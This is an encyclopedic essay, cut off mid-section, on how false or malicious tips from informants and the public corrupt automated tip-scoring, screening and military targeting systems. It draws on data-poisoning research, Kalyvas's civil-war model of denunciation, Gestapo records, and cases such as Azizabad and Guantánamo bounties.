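# False reports by informants and the public in automated targeting and screening systems

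## How reports reach automated systems and how they are abused

Armies, police forces, immigration agencies and welfare offices depend on other people to tell them what they cannot see. A report, or tip, is a statement to an authority by an informant or a member of the public that names a person, place or event. A report that accuses a particular person is a denunciation, whether or not it is true and whatever the motive. Authorities have collected denunciations for centuries, and people have long used them to take revenge or earn rewards.

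Software now translates, summarises, sorts and scores many reports before an official reads them. It belongs either to targeting systems, which help choose people or places for attack or arrest, or to screening systems, which sort people or cases by suspicion, risk or urgency. The volume of reports explains much of this automation. The FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, said in 2024 that the bureau often received about 4,000 calls and emails a day and had just passed 7,000 in a single day (The Washington Times, 2024).

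### The path of one report

In an invented example, Marek and Daniel run hardware shops on the same street, in a city where an armed group is active. Daniel is losing customers to Marek. He writes on the police tip page, in a language that few of the analysts read, that Marek stores rifles for the group in his back room and that a white van brings them on Tuesday nights. Marek does have a back room, and a white van does come on Tuesday nights, but it delivers paint.

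A web form records the time and asks for a category, and Daniel picks "weapons". Software translates his text and cuts it to two lines. Daniel had written that a customer told him about the rifles, but the summary omits the customer and states as fact that the shop holds weapons. A check of police, vehicle and business records then finds Marek's lease, the van's registration and a cousin whom police once arrested at a demonstration. A model combines the text with these matches and produces a score of 0.81, above the 0.75 threshold for nominating an address for a search, so Marek's shop goes on the list. An officer with forty nominations to review that shift looks at the summary, the score and a map, and approves the search. Police break down the door at four in the morning, find paint, and hold Marek for two days while they ask about the cousin.

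The officer's approval then enters the training data as an example of a good lead. The search found an empty back room, but that result goes into a different database, with a note that someone may have moved the weapons before the search.

US agencies describe similar versions of most of these steps. Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) reports that Patel, the bureau's director, wrote in May 2026 that AI tools transcribe calls to its threat centre, draft a summary and compare each call with other open complaints. He wrote that the tools also give every tip a "lead value" so that examiners see the most threatening calls first. At the immigration tip line, specialists query databases and refer leads to field offices, according to ICE's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a language model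 that summarises and categorises web tips for these specialists.

### Where the lie does its work

Daniel's lie can do harm at three points in this chain: the single case, the combined score, and the labels the model learns from.

In the single case, someone acts on one report about one person. The database search did little to protect Marek, and probably hurt him. A report is corroborated when a source that does not depend on the first reporter supports it. The vehicle register is such a source, but it corroborates only the van. The only evidence of the rifles in the file is Daniel's word. The search still added material to the file, and an officer in a hurry may mistake that material for confirmation.

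The combined score works differently, because a lie can change it without convincing anybody. If a neighbour complains about noise from Marek next year, the system may rank the complaint higher than the same complaint about Daniel, because Marek already has a weapons report against him. Scores also govern triage, the decision about which reports an official looks at first, or at all, so a false report with a high score can push an honest one down the queue.

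The FBI's scoring tool can determine whether a tip gets reviewed. In its 2023 inventory of AI uses, the Department of Justice described software that estimates, from the text of a tip or the synopsis of a call, the probability that the tip has lead value, for instance that it would justify a referral to a partner agency or contains a threat to life. Social media posts sent to the bureau go forward for review only if they score above a set threshold. In a 2019 email that FedScoop obtained and reported on in *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*, an FBI technology specialist warned colleagues that two tips in a small test sample would have been closed under the new workflow, and that the algorithm would not catch everything.

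A label is the recorded answer attached to a past case, and a model learns by imitating the labels. According to the Department of Justice, the FBI tool was trained on historical data generated by the people who reviewed complaints. A model trained this way estimates the chance that a reviewer would have treated a tip with this wording as a lead, which matches the chance that the tip is true only as far as reviewers found out the truth. If reviewers believed Daniel, the model learns that reports like his make good leads, which harms shopkeepers he has never heard of who also take deliveries at night.

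*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim et al., 2021) describes a similar, older attack on email filters, in which the attacker sent ordinary-looking mail from a blacklisted address. The filter marked the mail as spam because of the address and then trained on its own labels, so the attacker did not need to alter any labels directly. Not every system has this weakness. DHS lists its tip-line model as a commercial model with no additional training on agency data, so a false tip does not affect the model's training labels, though it can still cause harm in the case it concerns.

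### Why people abuse reporting channels

Laufer and Grupen (2022), in *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, made an early attempt to classify the threats that reporting platforms face and create. It is a short workshop paper, old enough that its example of a language model that might mass-produce plausible reports is GPT-3. They distinguish deceptive reports, abnormal reports (trolling, abuse, opinions, accidental calls), overloading, leaks of private information, coercion and surveillance. Sorting the same abuses by motive groups them differently and helps with defence, because a fine or filter that stops one kind of reporter may not stop another.

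Daniel's motive is to harm a rival. Laufer and Grupen call the result a weaponised report and give the example of swatting, in which a caller invents a serious crime so that armed police confront the victim. The sociologist Patrick Bergemann's *Denunciation and Social Control* (2017) offers an account of when this motive takes over, separating two models of denunciation. In the volunteer model, the authorities welcome accusations but offer nothing for them, so people denounce those they already dislike to raise their own standing relative to them in the community. Bergemann expects these denouncers to live closer to the people they name than denouncers in his other model do.

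The other model, which he calls coercion, covers people who inform for a reward or, more often, under a threat. They supply what the authorities seem to want. Someone who informs to meet a quota, or who accuses a neighbour to keep suspicion off their own family, may have nothing against the person they name. Laufer and Grupen have no class for reward-seekers, which is a serious gap for any agency that pays its informants.

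Other people report to serve a cause, out of loyalty to a government or hostility to a group, though this motive is easy to overestimate. Bergemann cites historians of modern Europe who found that few denunciations came from real ideological fervour, and that only a minority even used the language of devotion to nation or party.

Exaggeration is a milder abuse and perhaps a very common one. Someone with a real problem overstates it, using urgent wording or an invented detail, to have it handled sooner. A system that ranks tips by their text gives people a reason to do this. They may mean no harm, but anyone named in the report still bears the consequences.

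Finally, some people want the channel itself to fail. Flooding means sending so many worthless reports that the channel stops being useful. These can be silent calls, recorded music or scripted submissions. Laufer and Grupen distinguish flooding from "poison reports", which operators are meant to believe, so that the platform gradually loses its ability to tell true reports from false ones.

A person can extort money or silence by threatening to report someone, without ever filing a report. This abuse leaves no trace in any database, and checks on incoming reports cannot stop it, because the threat works through the victim's belief that the authority would act.

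A malicious report is one made to harm the person named, and it may be false, exaggerated or entirely accurate. Someone who reveals a former partner's immigration status or medical history to the authorities may get every detail right. Laufer and Grupen count such cases as information leakage. According to *Comparative Horrors* in the London Review of Books, the French revolutionaries tried to distinguish good informing from bad by motive. *Dénonciation* was the selfless exposure of the Revolution's enemies, while *délation* was self-interested sneaking that served tyrants. Either kind of accusation could be true or false. Bergemann points out that a true denunciation made from self-interest still serves the authorities, who can punish the offence. An agency that measures only accuracy would record someone who informs on a former partner out of spite as a reliable source.

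### How this differs from ordinary data poisoning

Machine-learning researchers use the term data poisoning for lies that reach a model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In targeted poisoning, the adversary wants wrong answers on a few chosen cases. The term can also cover corruption of the data a finished system uses to draw conclusions, and in that wider sense Daniel's report is poisoning too. But he does not closely resemble the attackers described in this literature.

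Studies of data poisoning differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, so ignorance of the software does not by itself distinguish a false informant from the attackers they describe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its parameter values at every step of training. NIST explains that researchers make such assumptions mainly to test systems against the worst case. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) can put content on the web like anyone else, but has no control over which pages end up in a model's training data.

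*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) probably has the standard model closest to what Daniel does. Each training example is labeled +1 or −1. The attacker flips some of the labels, knowing the general family of models in use but not the training procedure or the weights. The system's owner, whom the paper calls the victim, then trains a classifier *f* on the altered data. The attacker wants *f* to give a chosen verdict *y* on one target case *x*, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*. The target case is not in the training data, so the attacker can only influence its verdict by changing the labels of other cases. Daniel instead lies about his target directly and may be honest about everyone else. His victim is Marek, who does not own a model and may never learn that one exists.

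Defences rely on attackers being able to poison only a limited share of the samples, which Ramirez and colleagues say is usually under 30 percent, but even a tiny share can include every report about one person. One false tip among 4,000 in a day is 0.025 percent, too little to show up in a model's overall accuracy, yet it may be the only tip anyone has ever sent about Marek. A reporter's track record can also mislead. If Daniel has already sent the police twenty accurate tips about shoplifters, the false one leaves him with a record of 20 out of 21, or about 95 percent. A system that weights reporters by past accuracy would give his false report more weight because of the true ones.

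His real advantage is knowing details about Marek, including the room, the van and the day of the week. A stranger with a complete copy of the model's code would not have these details.

A person who files a false report doesn't need accomplices. If a hundred shopkeepers each denounce a competitor independently, a search for coordination would find no shared script, timing or plan. Such reports can still add up where many people resent the same minority. They will tend to accuse members of that minority, and a model trained on them may learn to associate the group with crime.

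### Five views and the questions between them

Researchers and officials draw very different conclusions from this. Many historians and sociologists think false accusation is inherent in informing, because an authority that asks neighbours to accuse one another will receive accusations motivated by quarrels as well as real information. *A Little Swine*, in the London Review of Books, recounts that the sociologist Jan Gross described denunciation as a "privatisation" of the totalitarian state because it let individuals use the state's force against their private enemies.

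Agencies that run tip lines tend to answer that reports are worth having if someone checks them before anyone acts on them. They argue that they cannot watch everything, that some tips prevent grave harm, and that a false tip that gets checked takes up little more than an investigator's time.

Many computer scientists look to aggregation algorithms to identify and discount false reports. These algorithms combine many reports into one estimate of what is true and can give unreliable reporters less weight. Automatic detection of false reports also appeals to ordinary users. *Bonik Somiti* (2026) describes a focus group on a complaints tool for informal online markets in Bangladesh, where one participant warned that people would file fake complaints out of personal grudges, and the group raised the idea of using an AI system to catch them.

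Economists tend to start with what the reporter stands to gain and ask whether rewards and penalties can make honesty the better choice. Punishing lies requires that someone eventually learn the truth. When nobody will, a method called peer prediction pays reporters based on how their answers relate to those of other reporters.

Some writers defend flooding as legitimate resistance. In *Data Leverage* (2021), Vincent, Li and colleagues argue that the public can gain power over technology companies by withholding or corrupting the data those companies depend on. Laufer and Grupen, who studied the call logs of a US hotline for victims of crimes attributed to immigrants, apply a similar idea to reporting platforms and write of "legitimate misuse".

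These views differ on four questions, the first of which is how many reports are false and whether anyone can tell. Answering it requires ground truth (facts established independently of the reports), which is often missing. If a search finds an empty back room, for example, the report may have been a lie or an honest mistake, or the search may have come too late.

Matching reports can confirm one another if the reporters observed the same thing separately. They add much less if the reporters are repeating one rumour, or if one person or group is running many false accounts that look like independent reporters (a Sybil attack).

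Automation could make false reports more harmful, because software can spread Daniel's accusation further and faster than a desk sergeant could. But software could also detect that the accusation came from the shop across the street.

Agencies rely heavily on the assurance that human review stops false reports before they do harm. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the US Department of Homeland Security avoids classifying its AI tools as high-risk by pointing to the person who reviews their output, and that this defence is fallacious.

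## The view that false accusation is built into informing

Scholars who hold this view base their argument on who is in a position to inform, so they do not need to claim that most informers lie. An authority asks for reports because it cannot see into people's homes and businesses. Neighbours, relatives, colleagues and competitors can, but they are also the people most likely to have a quarrel with the person they name. Daniel traded on the same street as Marek, so he knew when the white van came and also had a reason to want Marek gone.

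### A model of who denounces whom

The most developed version of the argument comes from research on civil wars. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his book on violence in such wars, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) starts from what he calls the identification problem, which is that fighters and spies hide among civilians and neither side can tell who they are. An armed group can respond by punishing whole villages, but this tends to backfire, because people who obey are then no safer than people who help the enemy, and may as well seek the enemy's protection. To punish only those who have helped the enemy, which Kalyvas calls selective violence, the group needs names, and residents are usually the best source.

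Residents have their own reasons to inform. They may support an armed group's cause, or they may want a rival's land, a cleared debt or revenge. The main deterrent is the risk that the victim's family will find out who talked and denounce that person to the other side. Armed groups offer anonymity to reduce this risk, but it works badly in small places. In one Greek village that Kalyvas studied, the Germans brought a hooded informer to the square, but so many people recognised him that he had to take the hood off.

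The model puts this choice into a short formula. Take two neighbours, A and B, who lean towards opposite sides. Let *x* be what A gains if A's side kills B, and let *y* be what A loses if B's side kills A. Kalyvas assumes that *y* is larger than *x*, since one's own death outweighs the satisfaction of a rival's. Let *q* be the probability that B's family retaliates with a denunciation of its own, and *p* the probability that A's side acts on A's accusation and succeeds. If only A denounces, A's expected gain is

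*p*(*x* − *qy*)

This is positive when *q* is smaller than *x*/*y*. In Kalyvas's simulation, *x* is 33 and *y* is 100, so A denounces B if the chance of retaliation is below about one in three. The bracket equals 33 − 10 = 23 when that chance is one in ten, so A denounces B, but it equals 33 − 50 = −17 when the chance is one in two, so A keeps quiet.

The chance of retaliation depends on who controls the village. The more firmly A's side holds the village, the harder it is for B's family to reach the other side and get it to act. Kalyvas divides territory into five zones, and the model predicts a different outcome for each.

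| Zone | Who controls it | Who is willing to denounce | Predicted selective violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government, fully | Government supporters | Little, because few people there help the rebels |
| 2 | Mostly government | Government supporters | High, by the government |
| 3 | Both sides equally | Almost nobody | Little, because nobody supplies names |
| 4 | Mostly rebels | Rebel supporters | High, by the rebels |
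| 5 | Rebels, fully | Rebel supporters | Little, because few people there help the government |

In zone 3, where the two sides are evenly matched, the model predicts peace for civilians, because anyone who denounces a neighbour can expect the same in return. This is surprising, since one might expect the most killing there.

A gains as much from the death of an innocent rival as from the death of a guilty one, so B's guilt does not affect A's decision. Guilt matters only to the armed group, which weighs the benefit of deterring people from helping the enemy against the anger that a killing causes. In a village that the rebels cannot enter, hardly anyone can be helping them, so the government assumes that most accusations there are false and does not act on them. After a few accusations are ignored, people stop making them. In this model, innocent people are protected in zone 1 because the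 authority does not believe accusations, and in zone 3 because potential accusers are afraid. Both protections are weak in zones 2 and 4.

A modern tip line with a web form that hides the reporter's name lowers *q* for honest and dishonest reporters alike, and in peacetime Marek's family would have no rival army to turn to. If the model is right about what restrains people, most of the restraint then has to come from the authority's willingness to disbelieve the reports it receives.

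### The test in Greece and later tests

In *Empirics II*, Kalyvas (2012) tested the model in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where civil war broke out in 1943 under German occupation. He took the village as his unit of analysis and used interviews, judicial archives and secondary sources to reconstruct who controlled each village and who killed whom there. The study covered about seventy villages, according to *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, his report to the foundation that funded his later fieldwork. The Argolid was ethnically homogeneous, so ethnic hatred could not account for differences between its villages. The number of lawsuits in a village before the war also did not predict how violent it became.

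The results broadly supported the model, but in some villages it predicted killings that did not happen. Kalyvas suggests that when people there avoided violence at a moment of high tension, they came to feel obliged to show one another the same restraint in later rounds, even where they would have benefited from denouncing someone. In other villages there was more violence than the model predicted, which he attributes to the desire for revenge. Even so, most revenge took place when retaliation was unlikely, which is consistent with the model.

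The test provides better evidence of where people died than of why they were accused. Kalyvas found Greeks who admitted to taking part in violence, but nobody who admitted to denouncing a neighbour. His accounts of motives therefore come mostly from other villagers, who may have had their own reasons for blaming a jealous brother or a greedy cousin.

Later studies support parts of the model and show where it fails. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reviews several of them. US military data on individual hamlets in Vietnam showed that selective violence by the Vietcong, the communist insurgents, was concentrated in hamlets they mostly but not fully controlled. There was relatively little such violence in hamlets that the two sides contested.

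Gonzalo Vargas found a different pattern in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja. Paramilitaries there killed selectively even in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled, where residents should have been too afraid to talk. Their information came mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides. The paramilitaries also killed for reasons unrelated to collaboration, such as protecting a racket or enforcing codes of conduct. Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues found that Israel used selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, which they attribute to the quality of the information available to the stronger side.

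These findings limit the claim that informing must serve private ends. An authority with enough money, prisoners or surveillance can get names without asking the neighbours. This changes who is likely to lie and about whom, but the names may still be false, since a captured fighter who wants to go home has reasons to please the interrogator.

### How armed groups check accusations

Kalyvas, too, separates the motive for a denunciation from its truth. He thinks false denunciations are common in civil wars, but that nobody can estimate what share of denunciations are false.

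The best figures he cites concern victims rather than reports. The historian Peter Hart checked British police and intelligence records for the people the IRA shot or punished as informers between 1916 and 1923, and concluded that most had never informed. In Peru, special antiterrorism courts convicted hundreds of people who later turned out to be innocent of aiding rebels, and by the summer of 2000 the state had released 1,089 of them. These figures show that the authorities often punished the wrong people, but not how many of those people a neighbour had lied about, since a rumour, a forced confession or a mistake can have the same result.

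Armed groups generally know that informants make false accusations. A Guatemalan officer told villagers to bring him guerrillas, but not people with whom they had a dispute over land, a cow, a woman or money. US soldiers in Iraq nicknamed operations based on personal vendettas after *The Jerry Springer Show*, a television programme known for family quarrels. One soldier told a reporter that one out of a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out.

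The most promising check on false accusations is a local person who knows about the quarrels behind them. A former member of a rebel committee in a Greek village told Kalyvas about a young man who kept accusing someone of speaking against the organisation. The committee member knew that the accused had come between the young man and his sister, and ignored him. In the small town of Ermioni, an assembly of eighty residents voted in June 1944 to hand more than half of fifteen prisoners to the Germans. The result surprised everyone, so a smaller committee sought advice in a neighbouring town. That town had just learned that the Germans had shot six men it had handed over, and Ermioni let all its prisoners go.

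But local people who check accusations can also invent them. In one Guatemalan town, the army's local agents staged battles and painted guerrilla slogans on walls to convince the army that rebels had infiltrated the town, which allowed the agents to run a protection racket. An officer looking for evidence of rebels would have found what the agents had fabricated.

Bringing in outsiders avoids local feuds but loses local knowledge. Making accusations public can discourage people from speaking. US commanders in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar had a list of 1,400 people with possible links to insurgents and considered asking local sheikhs to confirm or deny the names. They dropped the plan because few sheikhs would speak openly about a suspect in front of other Iraqis.

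Kalyvas thinks cross-checking accusations and punishing false accusers probably works best. Some groups did punish liars, and the German army in the occupied Soviet Union had some of them whipped in public. But checking takes time, staff and secure control of the area, and he found very few cases in which it worked during a civil war. The Spanish Inquisition and other established authorities put more effort into checking than armed groups did.

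Instead, once armed groups have a list of names, they often look for visible signs of disloyalty, such as a suspect occupation or frequent trips to a town the enemy holds. Kalyvas calls this secondary profiling, and it resembles the database search in Marek's case. In one Greek village, the rebels killed the mayor, probably after the brother of a woman he had falsely promised to marry accused him. The mayor's job also put him in frequent contact with the occupation authorities, which may have been the deciding factor. People were in the most danger if they had a personal enemy and also fitted the profile. A liar who knows the victim can check whether the victim fits the profile before making the accusation.

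The authority's own interest in accuracy may be the weakest safeguard against false accusations. Some Vietnamese insurgents had the slogan "Better to kill mistakenly than release mistakenly." Kalyvas argues that selective violence can deter people even when it often hits the wrong targets, provided that the public believes someone is choosing them with care. People help the enemy in secret, so when a neighbour is killed, most people cannot tell whether the accusation was true, and many assume that it was. He cites accounts of the Phoenix programme, the American-backed campaign against the Vietcong's civilian organisation, that describe it as both inaccurate and very effective. If that is right, an armed group can act on many false accusations and still deter people from helping its enemy.

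### Spain and the police archives

Laia Balcells (2010), in *Rivalry and Revenge*, studied the Spanish Civil War of 1936–1939, which had fixed front lines, unlike the Argolid war. She used data on killings in 1,062 Catalan municipalities. Behind the lines, one side had firm control, so the risk of retaliation could not explain much of the difference in killings between towns. Balcells found more killing where left and right had been closely matched in prewar elections. She argues that residents of these places had more reason to cooperate with the killers, because removing a few opponents could change who ran the town. Later in the war, places that had suffered violence from one side tended to see more violence from the other.

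This supports the idea that local people use outside forces for local ends, but one such end, control of the town hall, is political as well as personal. In *The Ontology of "Political Violence"* (2003), Kalyvas describes the same mixture in the Philippines under Japanese occupation. The historian Alfred McCoy investigated the 1942 assassinations of eight prominent men in Iloilo and traced all of them to prewar election rivalries. The rivals had taken up the new labels of "guerrilla" and "collaborator".

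Police states left better records of denunciation than civil wars did. Bergemann's later book, *Judge Thy Neighbor* (2019), compares the Spanish Inquisition, seventeenth-century Russia and Nazi Germany. The first two fit Bergemann's coercion model. The Inquisition offered leniency to people who confessed within a set period and expected them to name others, so many denounced to save themselves. Russian law required subjects to report insults to the tsar and punished silence severely. Nazi Germany fits the volunteer model, because ordinary people usually faced no such pressure and got no reward, but still sent the authorities many petty and false complaints. An agency can therefore change its informants' selfish motives by changing its incentives, but it is unlikely to attract only disinterested reporters.

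The most-cited figures on motive come from the files of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, in Düsseldorf. Robert Gellately (1990), in *The Gestapo and German Society*, reports the sociologist Reinhard Mann's findings from a sample of 825 cases, of which 213 (26 percent) began with a report from the public. Mann attributed 37 percent of those reports to private conflicts and 24 percent to loyalty to the regime, and could find no motive for the other 39 percent.

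Writers who quote only the 37 percent leave out the unknown cases. The private share would be 37 percent if none of these had a private motive and 76 percent if all of them did. The files also overrepresent cases in which the motive came out, for example because the police noticed a divorce or a disputed tenancy. Informers with a grudge had good reason to present themselves as patriots, which would make loyalty look more common as a motive than it was.

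The regime worried about people using its police for private ends. In 1941, according to Kalyvas, Gestapo headquarters sent its offices a memorandum on denunciations between relatives, particularly husbands and wives. Under the new rules, people who denounced a spouse had to state under oath whether they had begun or were considering a divorce. The justice minister added that even a denunciation that uncovered a serious crime would not automatically win a divorce case. This warning reduced what a spouse could gain from an accusation, whether or not it was true.

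### A grudge can produce a true report

The obvious objection to this view is that a private motive does not make a report false. People with grudges often know a great deal, and a quarrel may prompt them to talk. In occupied Norway, a woman told the Germans that British agents were using the village of Telavåg as a transit point. She was angry that she had not received her share of the coffee and other goods the agents brought. Her information was correct, and the Germans burned the village and deported its men. Kalyvas also gives the example of a wife who has always known that her husband is a spy but reports him only when she learns of his affair. An agency that rejected every report with a private motive would lose accurate reports like these.

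The objection defeats the crude version of the view, that malicious reports are worthless because they are malicious. A better version survives, in which the problem is that many people with grudges would report an enemy whether or not he had done anything.

In an invented example, 20 of a town's 1,000 adults help the rebels. People without a grudge accuse 4 of those 20 and, by mistake, 1 of the other 980, so 80 percent of their accusations are right. Suppose that 1 adult in 100 also has an enemy who accuses them regardless of the facts. That adds 10 accusations, of which on average 0.2 will name a real helper. The authority now has 15 accusations, of which about 4.2, or 28 percent, are right. Accusations made regardless of the facts are most harmful when guilt is rare, because nearly everyone they name is innocent.

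This arithmetic does not apply to the Norwegian case because the woman reported something she had seen. The useful question about a hostile reporter is therefore whether they would have made the same report if it were untrue. A grudge alone does not settle that, and neither does the amount of detail, since Daniel could describe the van and the back room accurately.

False accusations can also become true when they drive people to join an insurgency. A Guatemalan guerrilla said that she had joined the rebels to avoid death through *envidia* (envy), meaning denunciation to the army by a personal enemy. A Vietnamese village chief recalled that many people who disliked the Vietcong joined them because false accusations had left them nowhere else to go. Anyone who later checked the reports against the insurgency's membership would have counted them as correct.

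### Azizabad

On the night of 21 August 2008, American and Afghan forces raided Azizabad, a village in the western Afghan province of Herat, in search of a Taliban commander called Mullah Sadiq. After a firefight began, an American gunship fired on the houses. The United Nations mission and the Afghan government said about 90 civilians were killed, 60 of them children. The US military at first acknowledged between five and seven civilian deaths. After a further investigation that autumn, it raised that figure to 33 and said that 22 militants had also died.

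Villagers and Afghan officials said that a rival clan had deceived the Americans. People had gathered in the village to commemorate Timor Shah, a local strongman who had died in a feud some months earlier, and by their account an enemy of the family passed the gathering off as a Taliban meeting. In early 2009 an Afghan court convicted Mohammad Nader of supplying the false information and sentenced him to death. The case has become a standard example of how a private enemy can bring about an airstrike with a false report.

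Later investigations complicate this account. In 2010, a US Senate Armed Services Committee inquiry into private security contractors in Afghanistan found that ArmorGroup, which was guarding a construction project at the nearby Shindand air base, had hired its guards through two rival strongmen. Its staff nicknamed them Mr White and Mr Pink. Mr Pink's side killed Mr White, whose real name was Timor Shah. Shah's brother took over the contract and died in the raid, along with several of the company's guards. The committee nevertheless described the target as a Taliban meeting at the brother's house, and reported evidence of Taliban links on both sides of the feud. A 2019 *USA Today* investigation, which drew on military records of the operation, described it as a raid by the US military on its own security guards.

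The feud and the civilian deaths were real, but it is less certain that the tip was false. The men in the house could have worked for an American contractor and also dealt with the Taliban, as many armed men in the district had reason to do. Nader's conviction is weak evidence either way, because the Afghan government was under heavy pressure to show that somebody had misled the Americans. Even if the tip was partly true, it left out that families had gathered in the village and that the accuser's side was feuding with the hosts, the two facts that mattered most to the people there.

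### Abdul Raziq

At Azizabad the suspected liar had to persuade foreign forces to act. Abdul Raziq, a border police commander who later became police chief of Kandahar province, had his own American-backed armed force. He belonged to the Achakzai tribe, whose main local rivals were the Noorzai. In 2006 his men killed sixteen people, including a Noorzai smuggler whom he blamed for his brother's death. Raziq said they were Taliban infiltrators killed in a battle. Matthieu Aikins (2011), in *Our Man in Kandahar*, reported that Afghan investigators found otherwise.

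American forces trained, supplied and fought alongside Raziq's men for years because he was effective against the Taliban. *America's Monster* (*The New York Times*, 2024) documented 368 cases of people who disappeared at the hands of American-backed forces in Kandahar, and described how Raziq used the war and his allies' support to pursue his tribe's enemies. When the same ally names the enemy, makes the arrest and writes the account of it, few people are in a position to contradict him.

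Some Noorzai did fight for the Taliban, so an accusation against a particular Noorzai man could be correct. Raziq's treatment of the tribe had driven some of them to the Taliban, much as false accusations drove Vietnamese villagers to the Vietcong.

### Bounties and Guantánamo

People can also make false accusations for money rather than out of a grudge. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, American aircraft dropped leaflets promising large rewards for al-Qaeda and Taliban members. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his memoir *In the Line of Fire* (2006) that his country had handed 369 captives to the United States and earned millions of dollars in bounties.

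*Report on Guantanamo Detainees* (Mark Denbeaux, Joshua Denbeaux and colleagues, 2006) analysed the US government's unclassified summaries of the evidence against 517 prisoners. American forces had captured only 5 percent of them. Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan coalition allied with the United States, had captured 86 percent and handed them over while the US was offering rewards. The government classed 8 percent of the prisoners as al-Qaeda fighters, and by its own account 55 percent had committed no hostile act against the United States or its allies.

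The 86 percent counts transfers, not payments, though people often cite it as the share of prisoners who were sold. Pakistani police also had reasons other than money to arrest foreigners near the border. Joseph Felter and Jarret Brachman (2007), at the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, read nearly the same set of summaries and judged that 73 percent of them described a "demonstrated threat". The two studies differ mainly in what they count as dangerous. Neither could test whether the allegations in the summaries were true, and some could have come from captors who wanted a reward.

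Bounties still gave captors a reason to hand over people they had never met, which sets these cases apart from Daniel's. A check for past conflict between accuser and accused would not have caught captors who turned in strangers for money.

### Iraq's wanted lists

When Iraqi and Kurdish forces retook territory from Islamic State, the jihadist group that had held much of northern Iraq since 2014, they had to screen very large numbers of people who had lived under its rule. Soldiers at checkpoints and camps checked names against databases of wanted people. Some entries came from captured documents and interrogations, and others came from residents who accused people they knew.

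Human Rights Watch (2017), in *Flawed Justice*, found that forces detained people based on these lists, sometimes because their names resembled a wanted person's. It also reported accusations that seemed to be motivated by tribal, family, land or personal disputes. Many accusers had suffered terribly under Islamic State and were telling the truth. But people in the same communities also wanted to reclaim houses, avenge relatives and settle debts, and an accusation of membership could remove the other party for years. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many entries were false.

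The lists differ from the older practice of the village informer in that the person acting on an accusation may know nothing about its source. A committee member in Greece could remember that an accuser was in love with the suspect's sister. A soldier who finds a match at a checkpoint hundreds of kilometres away has only the name, and may not know that the entry began as one neighbour's word. People whom the Kurdish authorities had already tried or released also risked a second arrest when they crossed into areas under Baghdad's control, Human Rights Watch reported in 2018.

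## The view that checked reports are worth having

American and British forces in Iraq counted the tips they received, and researchers later obtained the records, so agencies that defend their tip lines can cite those counts.

### Information as the scarce resource

Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, start from the same problem as Kalyvas, that insurgents hide among civilians, and treat a civil war as a contest between three players. Rebels choose a level of violence, *v*. The government chooses how many public services to provide, *g*, and how hard to hunt the rebels. The community then decides whether to tell the government what it knows. If *n* measures how strongly the community prefers rebel rule, people inform when

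*v* + *g* > *n*

If *n* is 10 and *g* is 4, people stay silent until violence exceeds 6. Neither side knows *n* exactly, so each extra attack raises the risk that someone will talk.

Tips can decide such a war only if some civilians know what the insurgents are doing and the government is strong enough to act on what it learns. Berman and colleagues think Iraq met both conditions once American forces were there, and that many rural African conflicts do not meet the second. Their main example is the Iraqi province of Anbar, where residents had long known who the insurgents were. Local leaders began sharing this information in 2006. Violence rose briefly, then fell steadily until the end of 2007.

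The community in this model can talk or keep quiet, but it cannot lie. The model therefore explains why a true tip is valuable but assumes the government can recognise one.

*Small Wars, Big Data* (Berman, Felter and Shapiro, 2018) built a general account of modern insurgency on this idea. In a review titled *Lessons From the Long War*, Griffiths (2019), a US special forces officer who had served in Afghanistan, welcomed the practical lesson that an army does not need to win over a whole town because one tip may be enough. A hostile caller can also act without the rest of the town's support, since one false tip may be enough.

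### Phone coverage and attacks in Iraq

If tips reduce violence, violence should fall when informing becomes safer. Mobile phones let people call in tips from a private place, but insurgents also used them to coordinate attacks and set off bombs, so their net effect on violence was hard to predict. *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) measured that effect by matching the switch-on dates of 2,416 phone towers with reports of about 169,000 insurgent attacks between 2004 and 2009.

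They first compared monthly changes across 63 districts. In their strictest model, a district that gained about two towers had 1.1 fewer attacks the next month, a fall of 10 percent. That estimate is only marginally significant, and the effect faded after about two months.

The second comparison is more convincing. Some towers brought coverage to new areas, while others only added capacity where phones already worked. Shapiro and Weidmann looked at attacks in the 120 days before and after each of 1,859 towers went live. Where towers brought new coverage, attacks fell by about 40 percent of their average level, relative to areas where towers only added capacity. If the drop had occurred only because the phone company was good at guessing where fighting would die down, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of tower.

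The result depends on how new coverage is defined. It is clear when at least half of a tower's area must be new, but is no longer significant when the threshold is 90 percent. This is a weakness, though at the higher threshold the comparison group includes many towers that also covered substantial new areas.

Phones also help an army by letting it intercept calls. Shapiro and Weidmann reasoned that interception mostly helps catch leaders, who operate over a wide area, so it should reduce attacks across a district with no extra effect near a new tower. Tips from residents should reduce attacks both across the district and near the tower, and this was the pattern they found. They treat this as suggestive, since they had no data on tips or intercepts. They also cite a study of Africa in which new phone coverage was associated with more conflict, perhaps because many governments there could not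 act on what people told them.

### Informing after civilian deaths

Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used tip counts from newly declassified US military reports. The counts covered thirteen Iraqi provinces for sixty weeks in 2007 and 2008, with a median of 24 useful tips per province each week. They compared weekly changes in tips with changes in accidental civilian deaths the week before, reasoning that whether a bullet or bomb hits a bystander is largely a matter of chance.

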